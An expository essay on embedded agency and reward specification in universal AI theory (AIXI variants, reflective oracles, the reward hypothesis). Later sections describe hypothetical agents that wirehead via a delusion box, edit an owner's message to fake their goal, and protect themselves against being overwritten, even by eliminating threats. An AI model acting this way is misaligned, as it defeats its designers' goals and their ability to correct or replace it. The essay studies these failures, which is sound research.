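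*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. AIXI likewise adapts its actions to what it observes but assumes that its policy will stay in force. But a real machine runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything around it, and researchers call such an agent embedded.

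### Two gaps

The first gap is that no environment in AIXI's class contains AIXI. An environment that contained a second AIXI, such as an opponent in a game, would have to compute that agent's moves, which are harder to compute than anything in the class. AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict the rewards of its own policy only if the true environment has positive weight. An environment outside the class has none, so AIXI may never learn to predict the second AIXI.

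Computable versions have a similar problem. AIXItl takes far longer to choose an action than the time limit for the programs it considers, so it can't be one of them. In general, a predictor that runs many models takes longer than any one of them.

The second gap is that AIXI doesn't account for damage to its own reasoning. Suppose a pill gives a reward of 1 but makes the agent choose at random for the next ten rounds. In each of those rounds, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent knows which is which. Refusing the pill earns 10, while taking it earns 1 + 5 = 6 on average. But AIXI plans as though it will pick the best action in every later round, so it expects 1 + 10 = 11 from the pill and takes it.

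Experience won't correct this mistake if the history records the moves the agent actually made. Each reward is then the one an ordinary environment would give for that move, and AIXI doesn't treat its own moves as evidence. AIXI could learn about the pill's effect if the pill left its reasoning intact but made its arm move at random. The history would then record the commands AIXI gave, and a program in which commands stop working after the pill would predict the rewards better than one in which they keep working.

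### The anvil

Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares raised objections of this kind while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. In a 2014 post, *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argued that AIXI has no proper concept of its own death. It might drop an anvil on its own computer, because it considers no hypothesis in which its thinking happens there. In a 2015 paper, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares argued that a real agent has to reason about a world that is larger than the agent and computes it, whereas AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers.

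One reply is that AIXI can avoid anvils without understanding death. The programs it considers include some in which all reward stops once an anvil has fallen. A trainer could also follow light blows to its casing with low rewards, and some short programs would then predict that heavy blows are worse. Bensinger answered that such training teaches the agent to avoid particular dangers without giving it the right explanation of why they are dangerous. An agent that has learned to avoid falling objects may still accept a harmful change to its software.

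The reply is convincing for damage that lowers rewards while the agent can still learn. It is weaker for a danger that kills the agent the first time it occurs. People can predict that such a danger would kill them because they have seen it kill others who they know are built like them. AIXI would have to arrive at the same prediction purely as a pattern in its percepts.

The guarantee needs a single computable environment that stays right. For any finite history, some computable environment fits, but it may fail later and be replaced by another, and this can repeat without end, so the first gap remains.

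### One mixture for actions and percepts

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called Joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, so the same programs have to explain both the actions and the percepts. To choose an action, it uses the probability of each percept given the history and that action to plan for the highest expected reward. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers had usually assumed that this approach fails, but nobody had proved it.

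Joint AIXI's programs also predict actions, so it learns from its own choices. Suppose it has two equally probable hypotheses. In the first, the agent goes left 90% of the time and every action gives a reward of 1. In the second, the agent goes left 10% of the time and every action gives 0. The direction doesn't affect the reward, so AIXI expects 0.5 either way. Joint AIXI goes left, because it treats going left as evidence that raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, while going right would lower it to 0.1.

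This resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, which AIXI follows, the available actions would be equally good here.

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture in a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment echoes the choice as the reward. AIXI's mixture learns this whatever the agent does, because the echo program keeps at least a fixed share of the weight. The joint mixture fails to learn it for some sequences of actions. Its predictions of the next echo never settle near certainty, and the probability it gives to the whole series of echoes falls to zero.

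This happens because the programs also have to predict the actions. A program that treats the actions as coin tosses predicts every echo correctly, but the probability it assigns to the history halves with each action. Other programs may predict the actions better but stop before the echo, and these can eventually outweigh it.

No computer program can generate a sequence of actions that defeats the mixture in this way. If a 100-bit program could, a slightly longer one would print the actions together with their echoes, and Solomonoff's theorem would limit the mixture's errors on that sequence.

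Normalising the mixture also removes the failure, at least in deterministic environments. This means rescaling the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. For example, if the mixture gives the correct echo a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, the remaining 0.39 is the chance that nothing follows. After rescaling, the correct echo has a probability of about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment that never breaks off, the normalised mixture's probability for the actual next percept approaches 1, whatever the actions are. So in the echo environment, the original mixture's lasting error is that it assigns too much probability to the interaction ending, not to the wrong echo. It is not known whether normalisation also works in environments that involve chance, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

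In these results, Wyeth and Hutter allow for the worst possible sequence of actions because Joint AIXI's real choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than anything its programs can do, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about them. But Joint AIXI picks its actions to earn reward, and the best policy in the echo environment is to choose 1 every time, which is very easy to predict. The proof shows a weakness in how the agent predicts, but nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would ever produce a sequence that makes its own mixture's predictions fail, or whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

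Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise, which turns each joint model into an environment and then averages the environments, updating their weights only by how well they predict percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or Joint AIXI's does. It appears to combine causal and evidential reasoning, though it weighs hypotheses by causal standards.

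### The grain-of-truth problem

The worst-case assumption would be unnecessary if an agent's hypotheses included agents like itself. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in game theory in 1993. In their model, players in a repeated game start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and always play the best response to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs give some weight to the others' actual strategies, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

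Matching Pennies shows why the condition is hard to meet. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes the other follows some deterministic computable strategy, gives every such strategy a positive weight, and responds with a deterministic strategy. If both players' strategies were computable, each player would eventually predict the other's moves almost perfectly and win nearly every round. They can't both win, so at least one must be using an uncomputable strategy, which the other had ruled out.

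Adding the missing strategy to the class doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the other player's beliefs, and that player's best response may then be yet another strategy outside the class. A solution needs a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

Small classes with this property exist. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects in every round. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class consists of strategies that cooperate up to some round, or forever, but switch to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. A player who expects the other to defect in round 50 does best to defect in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But these players can't consider an opponent who forgives. According to *Limit-Computable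 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), it took 22 years to find a rich class that works.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that avoids this regress. A program can query it about whether another program's probability of printing "heads" is greater than some number p. The oracle answers without running the other program, which may itself query the same oracle.

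The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and always answers no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing heads is greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print tails, and if it always answered no, the program would always print heads, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program's probability of printing heads is exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

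If a program prints heads with probability 0.3, tails with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats its probability of heads as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.8. This divides the missing 0.5, which would complicate the theory of AIXI, between heads and tails, though the division is arbitrary.

The oracle also lets a player choose a best response. On a scale from 0 to 1, let V(heads) and V(tails) be the values the player expects from the two moves. The player builds a program that prints heads with probability

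½ + ½ × (V(heads) − V(tails))

and asks whether this is more than one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the program's probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the player shows heads. If the values are equal, either move is a best response, and the oracle's possibly random answer decides. Ties, which are one of the obstacles to computing AIXI exactly, therefore cause no difficulty.

In a single round of Matching Pennies between two such players who know each other's programs, the oracle has to randomise. If the second player showed heads 60% of the time, the first would always show heads, and the second would then always show tails. The only consistent result is that both show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

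### What the oracle makes possible

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. They prove that this class contains every computable strategy, as well as a best response for players with any reasonable prior over the class. This solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a very wide range of strategies.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are the strategies that use them, although the oracle sounds even less realistic than AIXI. AIXI without a margin of error may not be limit-computable, so adding other agents to the theory may have made its ideal agent easier to approximate.

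Suppose first that the players know the rules of a repeated game, see each other's moves, and have a suitable prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that from some round on, their play closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually show heads about half the time.

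This result is unexpected because a Bayesian player always has a best response that involves no randomness. Two earlier theorems seemed to rule it out. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can satisfy four natural-looking conditions at once. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one that only makes moves the random one makes reasonably often. The new class violates this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the tth program on a list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each eventually makes a move that this strategy never makes.

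Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that equilibrium breaks down if someone adds a tiny random amount to every payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players stop randomising and become either predictable or wrong about each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can produce exact ties, because it fills in the probabilities of programs that never finish. This answers the mathematical objection, but the result depends heavily on the oracle, which leads the players to randomise by making their options exactly equal in value.

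Players who don't know the game can't rely on best responses to their beliefs, because a Bayesian player may never try an action it wrongly believes to be dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent explores by drawing an environment at random from its beliefs and acting as if it were the true one. The players may start out not knowing the payoffs, or even that the other players exist. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time. As with asymptotic optimality in general, the best response is judged from the player's current situation, which may already be a trap.

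All these theorems require the players to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is more natural for an agent trying to predict itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It uses one mixture to predict percepts and another to predict its own actions. Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead, whereas AIXI plans its whole future. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

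At first, this improves on the agent's expected behaviour by only one step. As the agent learns that it always makes such improvements, it expects to keep making them, so its estimates account for more and more planning. Catt and colleagues used this idea to show that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI under certain conditions.

The proof requires the agent's own policy to be in the class of policies it considers, which is another version of the grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle. The proof also requires, roughly, that the agent's self-prediction not be much less reliable after unusual actions than after typical ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff mixtures don't satisfy this second condition, so the proof doesn't cover the universal case.

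Self-AIXI could handle the pill better than AIXI. If the history includes earlier pills followed by random choices, Self-AIXI can use its model of itself to predict that it will also choose randomly after the next pill. It then values the pill at 6 and refuses it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by researchers at Google and elsewhere, including Hutter, proposes agents that predict with a single mixture over "universes", which are rules that produce both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI also predicts this way, but here the class of universes includes ones that contain such agents, so an agent can learn to predict itself and others like it.

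| Agent | What it predicts | Are its own actions evidence about the rest of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | No |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, with separate mixtures | No |
| Joint AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, with one mixture | Yes |
| Embedded agent | The same, in universes that may contain agents like itself | Yes |

Predicting its own actions doesn't by itself protect an agent from the pill. The embedded agent that plans its whole future ignores its self-prediction when it plans and assumes it will choose the best action each time. Only the versions that look a limited number of steps ahead use the self-prediction, and they use it for everything after those steps.

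### How copies can cooperate

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

An embedded agent may think that the other player is a copy of itself. Let q be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the probability that a player who isn't a copy would cooperate. A copy will make the same choice as the agent, so the expected rewards are:

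cooperating: 2 × (q + (1 − q) × r)

defecting: 1 + 2 × (1 − q) × r

The difference is 2q − 1, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Its choice is evidence of what a copy will do, though it doesn't cause the other player to cooperate.

The agents don't have to know at the start that they are copies. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and initially give a 20% probability to the other being a copy. Suppose also that their prior gives an independent player whose opponent keeps defecting a 60% chance of defecting in the first round, 40% of defecting in both of the first two, 30% in all of the first three and 24% in all of the first four.

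| Rounds in which both have defected | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 51% |

Both agents defect for four rounds. Each matching move is evidence that they are copies, because a copy would always match and an independent player might not. In the fifth round the probability that they are copies is above one half, so both cooperate from then on.

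Whether the agents eventually cooperate depends on their prior. If 10% of the prior weight for independent players is on strategies that defect forever against a defector, the agents eventually cooperate only if they initially assign a probability above 1/11 (about 9%) to being copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that Occam's razor favours a high initial probability, since a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good argument when the agents are complicated, but the description is shorter only by the length of the second agent's program, which is small for a strategy as simple as "always defect".

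An agent like AIXI, which treats its actions only as causes, can also cooperate, but for a mistaken reason. If it gives enough weight to an environment in which the other player copies its moves, it will come to believe that cooperating makes the other player cooperate. It then behaves the same way as an embedded agent, but only the embedded agent has a correct explanation of why its moves match the other player's.

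The paper proves that embedded agents whose hypotheses include their real universe approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. In repeated games with known payoffs, if all the agents also share the same mixture, their play approaches an equilibrium in which they agree about how the others' choices depend on their own. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of this kind, though it is never a Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

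Outside repeated games with known payoffs, the subjective version of embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing. The paper proves that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. A dogmatic belief that any change of policy would be disastrous is enough, so embedded agents, like AIXI, need some way of exploring.

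The paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to ensure that the agents' hypotheses include their real universe. The inductor answers questions about the universal mixture's own predictions, and the programs in that mixture can query it. It is closer to Solomonoff's method because programs that never finish contribute nothing to the predictions. But it requires all agents to share the same prior and plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while a reflective oracle allows different priors and unlimited planning.

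### Agents made of bits

All these agents are still separated from the rest of the world by a boundary, and they interact across it through a fixed set of actions and percepts. They also have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve its own program.

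Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence, a series of models that place the agent more and more fully inside the computation that runs the universe. In the most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the universe's tape. Damage to its reasoning needs no special treatment, because an anvil or a pill changes those bits as it changes any others. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's fixed boundary is unrealistic, but the theory needs it to identify the agent's own actions and compare policies.

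## Reward as a stand-in for goals

AIXI's reward also comes from outside this boundary. Legg and Hutter put the goal in the environment so that a tester can set a new task without changing the agent, much as a trainer can reward a dog for any trick. This has a drawback, which Legg and Hutter take from research on animals. The subject has to learn what the task is as well as how to do it, and a low score doesn't show which it failed to learn.

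They admit that a model with a separate goal system would be more accurate. When someone touches a hot stove, for instance, the pain comes from the person's own nervous system. But they didn't want to give the agent complete control over reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum in every round, making the measure meaningless. They suggest that the human equivalent of this self-reward might be taking drugs.

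So the model works only if reward can express the goal and the agent can't tamper with it.

### Which goals a reward can express

In 2004 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories and among lotteries over histories, and start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions on preferences.

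Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Continuity requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is as good as the banana. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.

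Preferences that meet these conditions give every history a utility. One can turn utility into reward by making each round's reward equal to the change in utility. If the history so far has a utility of 0.3 and the next round raises it to 0.5, the reward is 0.2. But whoever assigns the reward may have to remember the entire history.

In most reinforcement learning, reward depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition. It allows an opening step t to add a fixed amount to the utility of whatever history h follows, and to shrink differences between later histories by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

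u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Someone who wants variety at meals violates this condition. This person prefers salad for dinner after soup at lunch, and soup after salad, so the formula would have to give each dish a higher utility than the other. A reward that depends on both meals would solve the problem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reports that even for some rational preferences that ignore the past, adding up rewards isn't enough, and the agent also needs a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

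The fifth condition is not an obstacle for AIXI, because its environments can depend on the whole history of interaction. Wyeth and Hutter note that results about the reward hypothesis typically rest on assumptions about memory that don't apply to universal agents. Legg and Hutter's environments can't give negative rewards, so they can't cancel earlier reward when utility falls. If there is a last round, however, they can give all the reward then.

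The first four conditions exclude some goals. For example, a judge may find that neither justice nor mercy is better, but that they aren't equally good, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

Reward may also be unable to represent a goal that limits an average. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, provided that the chance of an accident is at most 1%. Fast driving gives 20 trips a day with a 2% chance of an accident, while slow driving gives 10 trips with no risk. The firm prefers slow driving, because fast driving breaks the limit. Now suppose that the taxi stays in the garage on half of all days, chosen at random. Fast driving then averages 10 trips with a 1% risk, and slow driving averages 5 trips. The firm now prefers fast driving, because it is within the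 limit. This reversal violates independence, so no reward signal can represent the goal, even one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind. A defender of expected utility would reply that the firm should weigh accidents against trips instead of setting a limit. If one accident counts as much as 600 trips, slow driving is better in both cases.

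These results also concern only preferences about histories of actions and observations. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, but the goal is still about what somebody observes. An owner who wants a dog to be well, and not just to look well on camera, has a goal that is about more than observations.

### The delusion box

An agent that maximises a signal may prefer controlling the signal to doing what the signal was meant to reward. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* analysed the problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between the environment and the agent. In each round the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a short program to the box. The box runs the program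 on the environment's observation and passes the result to the agent, though at first the program changes nothing.

An agent that seeks reward can program the box to report a reward of 1 in every round. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box is real. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if it would earn full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore prefers the box once

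p > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent has to be more than 67% sure that the box is real, and if r is 0.9, more than 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. AIXI might stop exploring before it discovers the box, but then it would avoid using the box only because it doesn't know the box exists.

They compare this agent with three others:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
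|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward received | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Seeing, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal | Shows itself the observations it wants to see |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something predictable, such as endless zeros |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

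The goal-seeking agent values success half as much for each round of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten rounds and faking it takes one, the agent fakes it even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 500 chance that the box is real. This agent and the prediction-seeking agent also stop seeing the world, because they replace what they see. The reward-seeking agent needs to change only the reward, so it can still watch the rest of the world.

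The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it learns nothing from fake observations about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may be the best for a general AI. That seems too generous, since an agent that seeks only information has no reason to do anything useful for people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly notes that knowledge-seeking agents have a very specialised utility function.

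The box also gives an agent a reason to protect itself. Suppose the environment can overwrite the agent's program with one that always receives a reward of 0. An agent using the box receives a reward of 1 every round until it is overwritten, so it maximises its reward by surviving. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that knows its environment and for this one kind of replacement, but they expect learning agents to behave similarly. A goal-seeking agent might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats so that it can use its box safely, so an agent that deludes itself may be dangerous as well as useless.

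A world with a delusion box is computable, so it counts towards the Legg–Hutter score. In that world, the formula gives a higher value to an agent that uses the box to fake its reward than to one that does its task imperfectly. Legg and Hutter could reply that the environment defines the task, so in this world using the box is the task. That reply is consistent, but it means a designer can't be sure of setting a goal by choosing what to reward.

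### Learning what to want

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that are uncertain about their own utility function and learn it from experience. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that such an agent judges each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely if that future happened. The post's example is a drone that delivers a sandwich to its owner, who may be at home or at work.

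Suppose the two places are equally likely, and the drone succeeds in 95% of flights to the home and 60% of flights to the office. If it asks the owner where to go, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775. But suppose it learns the destination by believing whatever is in the owner's message, and it can edit the message. Then it changes the message to "home" and flies there, because it expects a utility of 0.95 from doing so.

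A proper Bayesian agent can't make its beliefs more convenient in this way. The average of the beliefs it might hold later, weighted by their probabilities, must equal its present belief. Editing the message would always raise the probability of "home" from 50% to 100%, which would break this rule, so the agent has to treat the edited message as no evidence. Editing it and flying home is then worth only 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so asking is better. Likewise, if the agent treats reward as evidence of what its trainer wants, it learns nothing about that from a reward it produced itself.

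Somebody has to specify how strongly each possible observation supports each utility function, including when the agent has tampered with the observation, and a mistake in that specification becomes a mistake in the goal. An agent's present values may also lead it to manipulate what it learns. For example, a drone that already prefers short flights has a reason not to ask where its owner is. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

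### Caring about the world behind the observations

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) bases utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent first finds the most probable model given its history, then calculates utility from the state of that model, averaging over states if it is unsure which is true. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid delusions that kept him from knowing how they really were.

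In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains three switches, and the agent can see only two. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the position of the third. The switches normally follow a fixed pattern, but in each round there is a 1% chance that one of them breaks the pattern. The agent could use a delusion box to change what it sees, but it would then lose track of the third switch. After 100 rounds without looking, the chance that the pattern is undisturbed is 0.99^100, about 37%. Hibbard proves that the agent in this example doesn't use the box. If the world involved no chance, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to look, so it would have no reason to either use or avoid the box.

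This is a better answer to the delusion box than knowledge-seeking, because the agent can still have a goal that people care about. But the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the designer specifies "the variable that the agent can't observe", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits that description. In a richer world, a description such as "the dogs are happy" might fit nothing in the model, or several things.

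AIXI makes this especially hard because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. Two programs could always predict the same camera images even though one contains a variable for each dog's mood and the other simulates atoms and never represents dogs. No observation could then show which program has the right variables. A designer would need a rule for finding happy dogs inside any program, and nobody has one.

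Hibbard accepts that the method can't work for an agent that knows nothing about its environment. He replies that this problem affects any goal, since even an ordinary reward signal assumes that the environment gives the agent accurate instructions. This is fair, and it counts against the idea that reward is a neutral way to set goals. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* he answers a different objection, that the agent's model may be wrong. He says that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will have more immediate problems than self-delusion. But an agent could model the atoms in a room accurately and still not know which of them make up a dog.

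Replacing reward would also change the Legg–Hutter score, because its sum over environments currently covers different goals as well as different worlds. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over utility functions too, with more weight on simple ones. One respondent objects that utility functions describe states of the world, which the agent generally can't fully observe.

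Wyeth and Hutter limit themselves to utilities that depend only on the history. Their version of AIXI doesn't need rewards, so the environment only has to produce observations. They require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens after round n matters less and less as n grows. To show why, they describe a game in which the agent can press a button once, earning 1 − 1/t if it does so in round t. Pressing in round 10 gives 0.9 and pressing in round 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait another round, and no policy is best. Continuity rules out such games and still allows a very wide range of goals, but it doesn't help a designer find one that describes what they want.

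### Death as a reward of zero

A designer who chooses a utility function for AIXI also has to deal with semimeasures, which leave some probability that there won't be a next percept. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions.

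Martin and colleagues prove that the agent assigns this kind of death the same value as entering a state where it gets a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program in the zero, because a history that has ended adds nothing more to the sum of rewards.

Suppose an agent knows that it will get a reward of 0.6 every round if it stays away from a cliff, and that the interaction will end at once if it jumps. If we divide the total discounted reward by the sum of the discount factors, as before, staying is worth 0.6 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. Now lower every reward by 1, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1. Staying is now worth −0.4, but jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

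In ordinary reinforcement learning, this change would make no difference, because when no probability is missing, lowering every reward by 1 lowers the value of every policy by 1 and keeps their ranking the same. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. It seeks such a death if all rewards are negative. Adding an explicit death state to the model would remove the effect, because that state's reward could then be lowered along with the others.

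AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, and surviving makes it more confident that the environment is safe. Suppose it gives equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of ending the interaction in each round. If the agent survives 20 rounds, the probability it gives to the dangerous one falls to 0.9^20 / (1 + 0.9^20), or about 11%. But if it is in the dangerous environment, the risk in the next round is still 10%. Only its own death could be evidence for the danger, and it can't learn from that. The reasoning is sound, because among many such agents split evenly between the two environments, about 89% of those still alive after 20 rounds would be in the safe one.

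AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that nothing could kill it. If the only danger is the cliff and AIXI never jumps, it receives the same percepts whether or not jumping would kill it, so its belief about jumping doesn't change. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal".

They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. Such an agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that the agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to destroy itself. The proposal also depends on missing probability matching the agent's real chance of being destroyed, and a program can stop producing predictions for reasons unrelated to danger.

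### Missing probability as ignorance

In December 2025 Wyeth and Hutter proposed treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents every probability distribution that can be made by dividing the missing probability among possible continuations. The agent judges a policy by how well it does under the worst of these distributions. The Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1, gives this worst-case value.

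If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same value as death, as mentioned earlier. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever:

| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Jumping, if missing probability means death | 0 | 0 |
| Jumping, if it means ignorance | 0 | −1 |

Under the ignorance reading, the agent stays in both cases. Lowering every reward by 1 lowers the worst case by 1, so it never changes the ranking.

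The two readings also disagree when every reward is positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's example with a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 if missing probability means death. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still pays 1 in every round. The value W of always taking the risky action then satisfies

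W = ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × W) + ½ × 1

The first term covers the case where the reward arrives, and the second covers the case where the prediction breaks off. The solution is W = 4/3. The safe action is worth only 1, so the agent takes the risk, which is a bad choice if the interaction actually ends.

For general utility functions, the death reading requires a utility for every finite history as well as every infinite one. A designer can then specify, for example, that finishing a task and being switched off is better than carrying on. The ignorance reading needs utilities only for infinite histories, because a history that breaks off gets the utility of its worst continuation. It can't express a preference for being switched off, since no ending can be better than the worst way of continuing.

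The ignorance reading is easier to compute in one respect. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This can fail under the death reading, for instance when rewards may be negative. The practical gain is small, because approximating AIXI to within a margin doesn't require this property.

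Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead. One option is to normalise the mixture, as Solomonoff did, but there doesn't seem to be a single standard way to do this.
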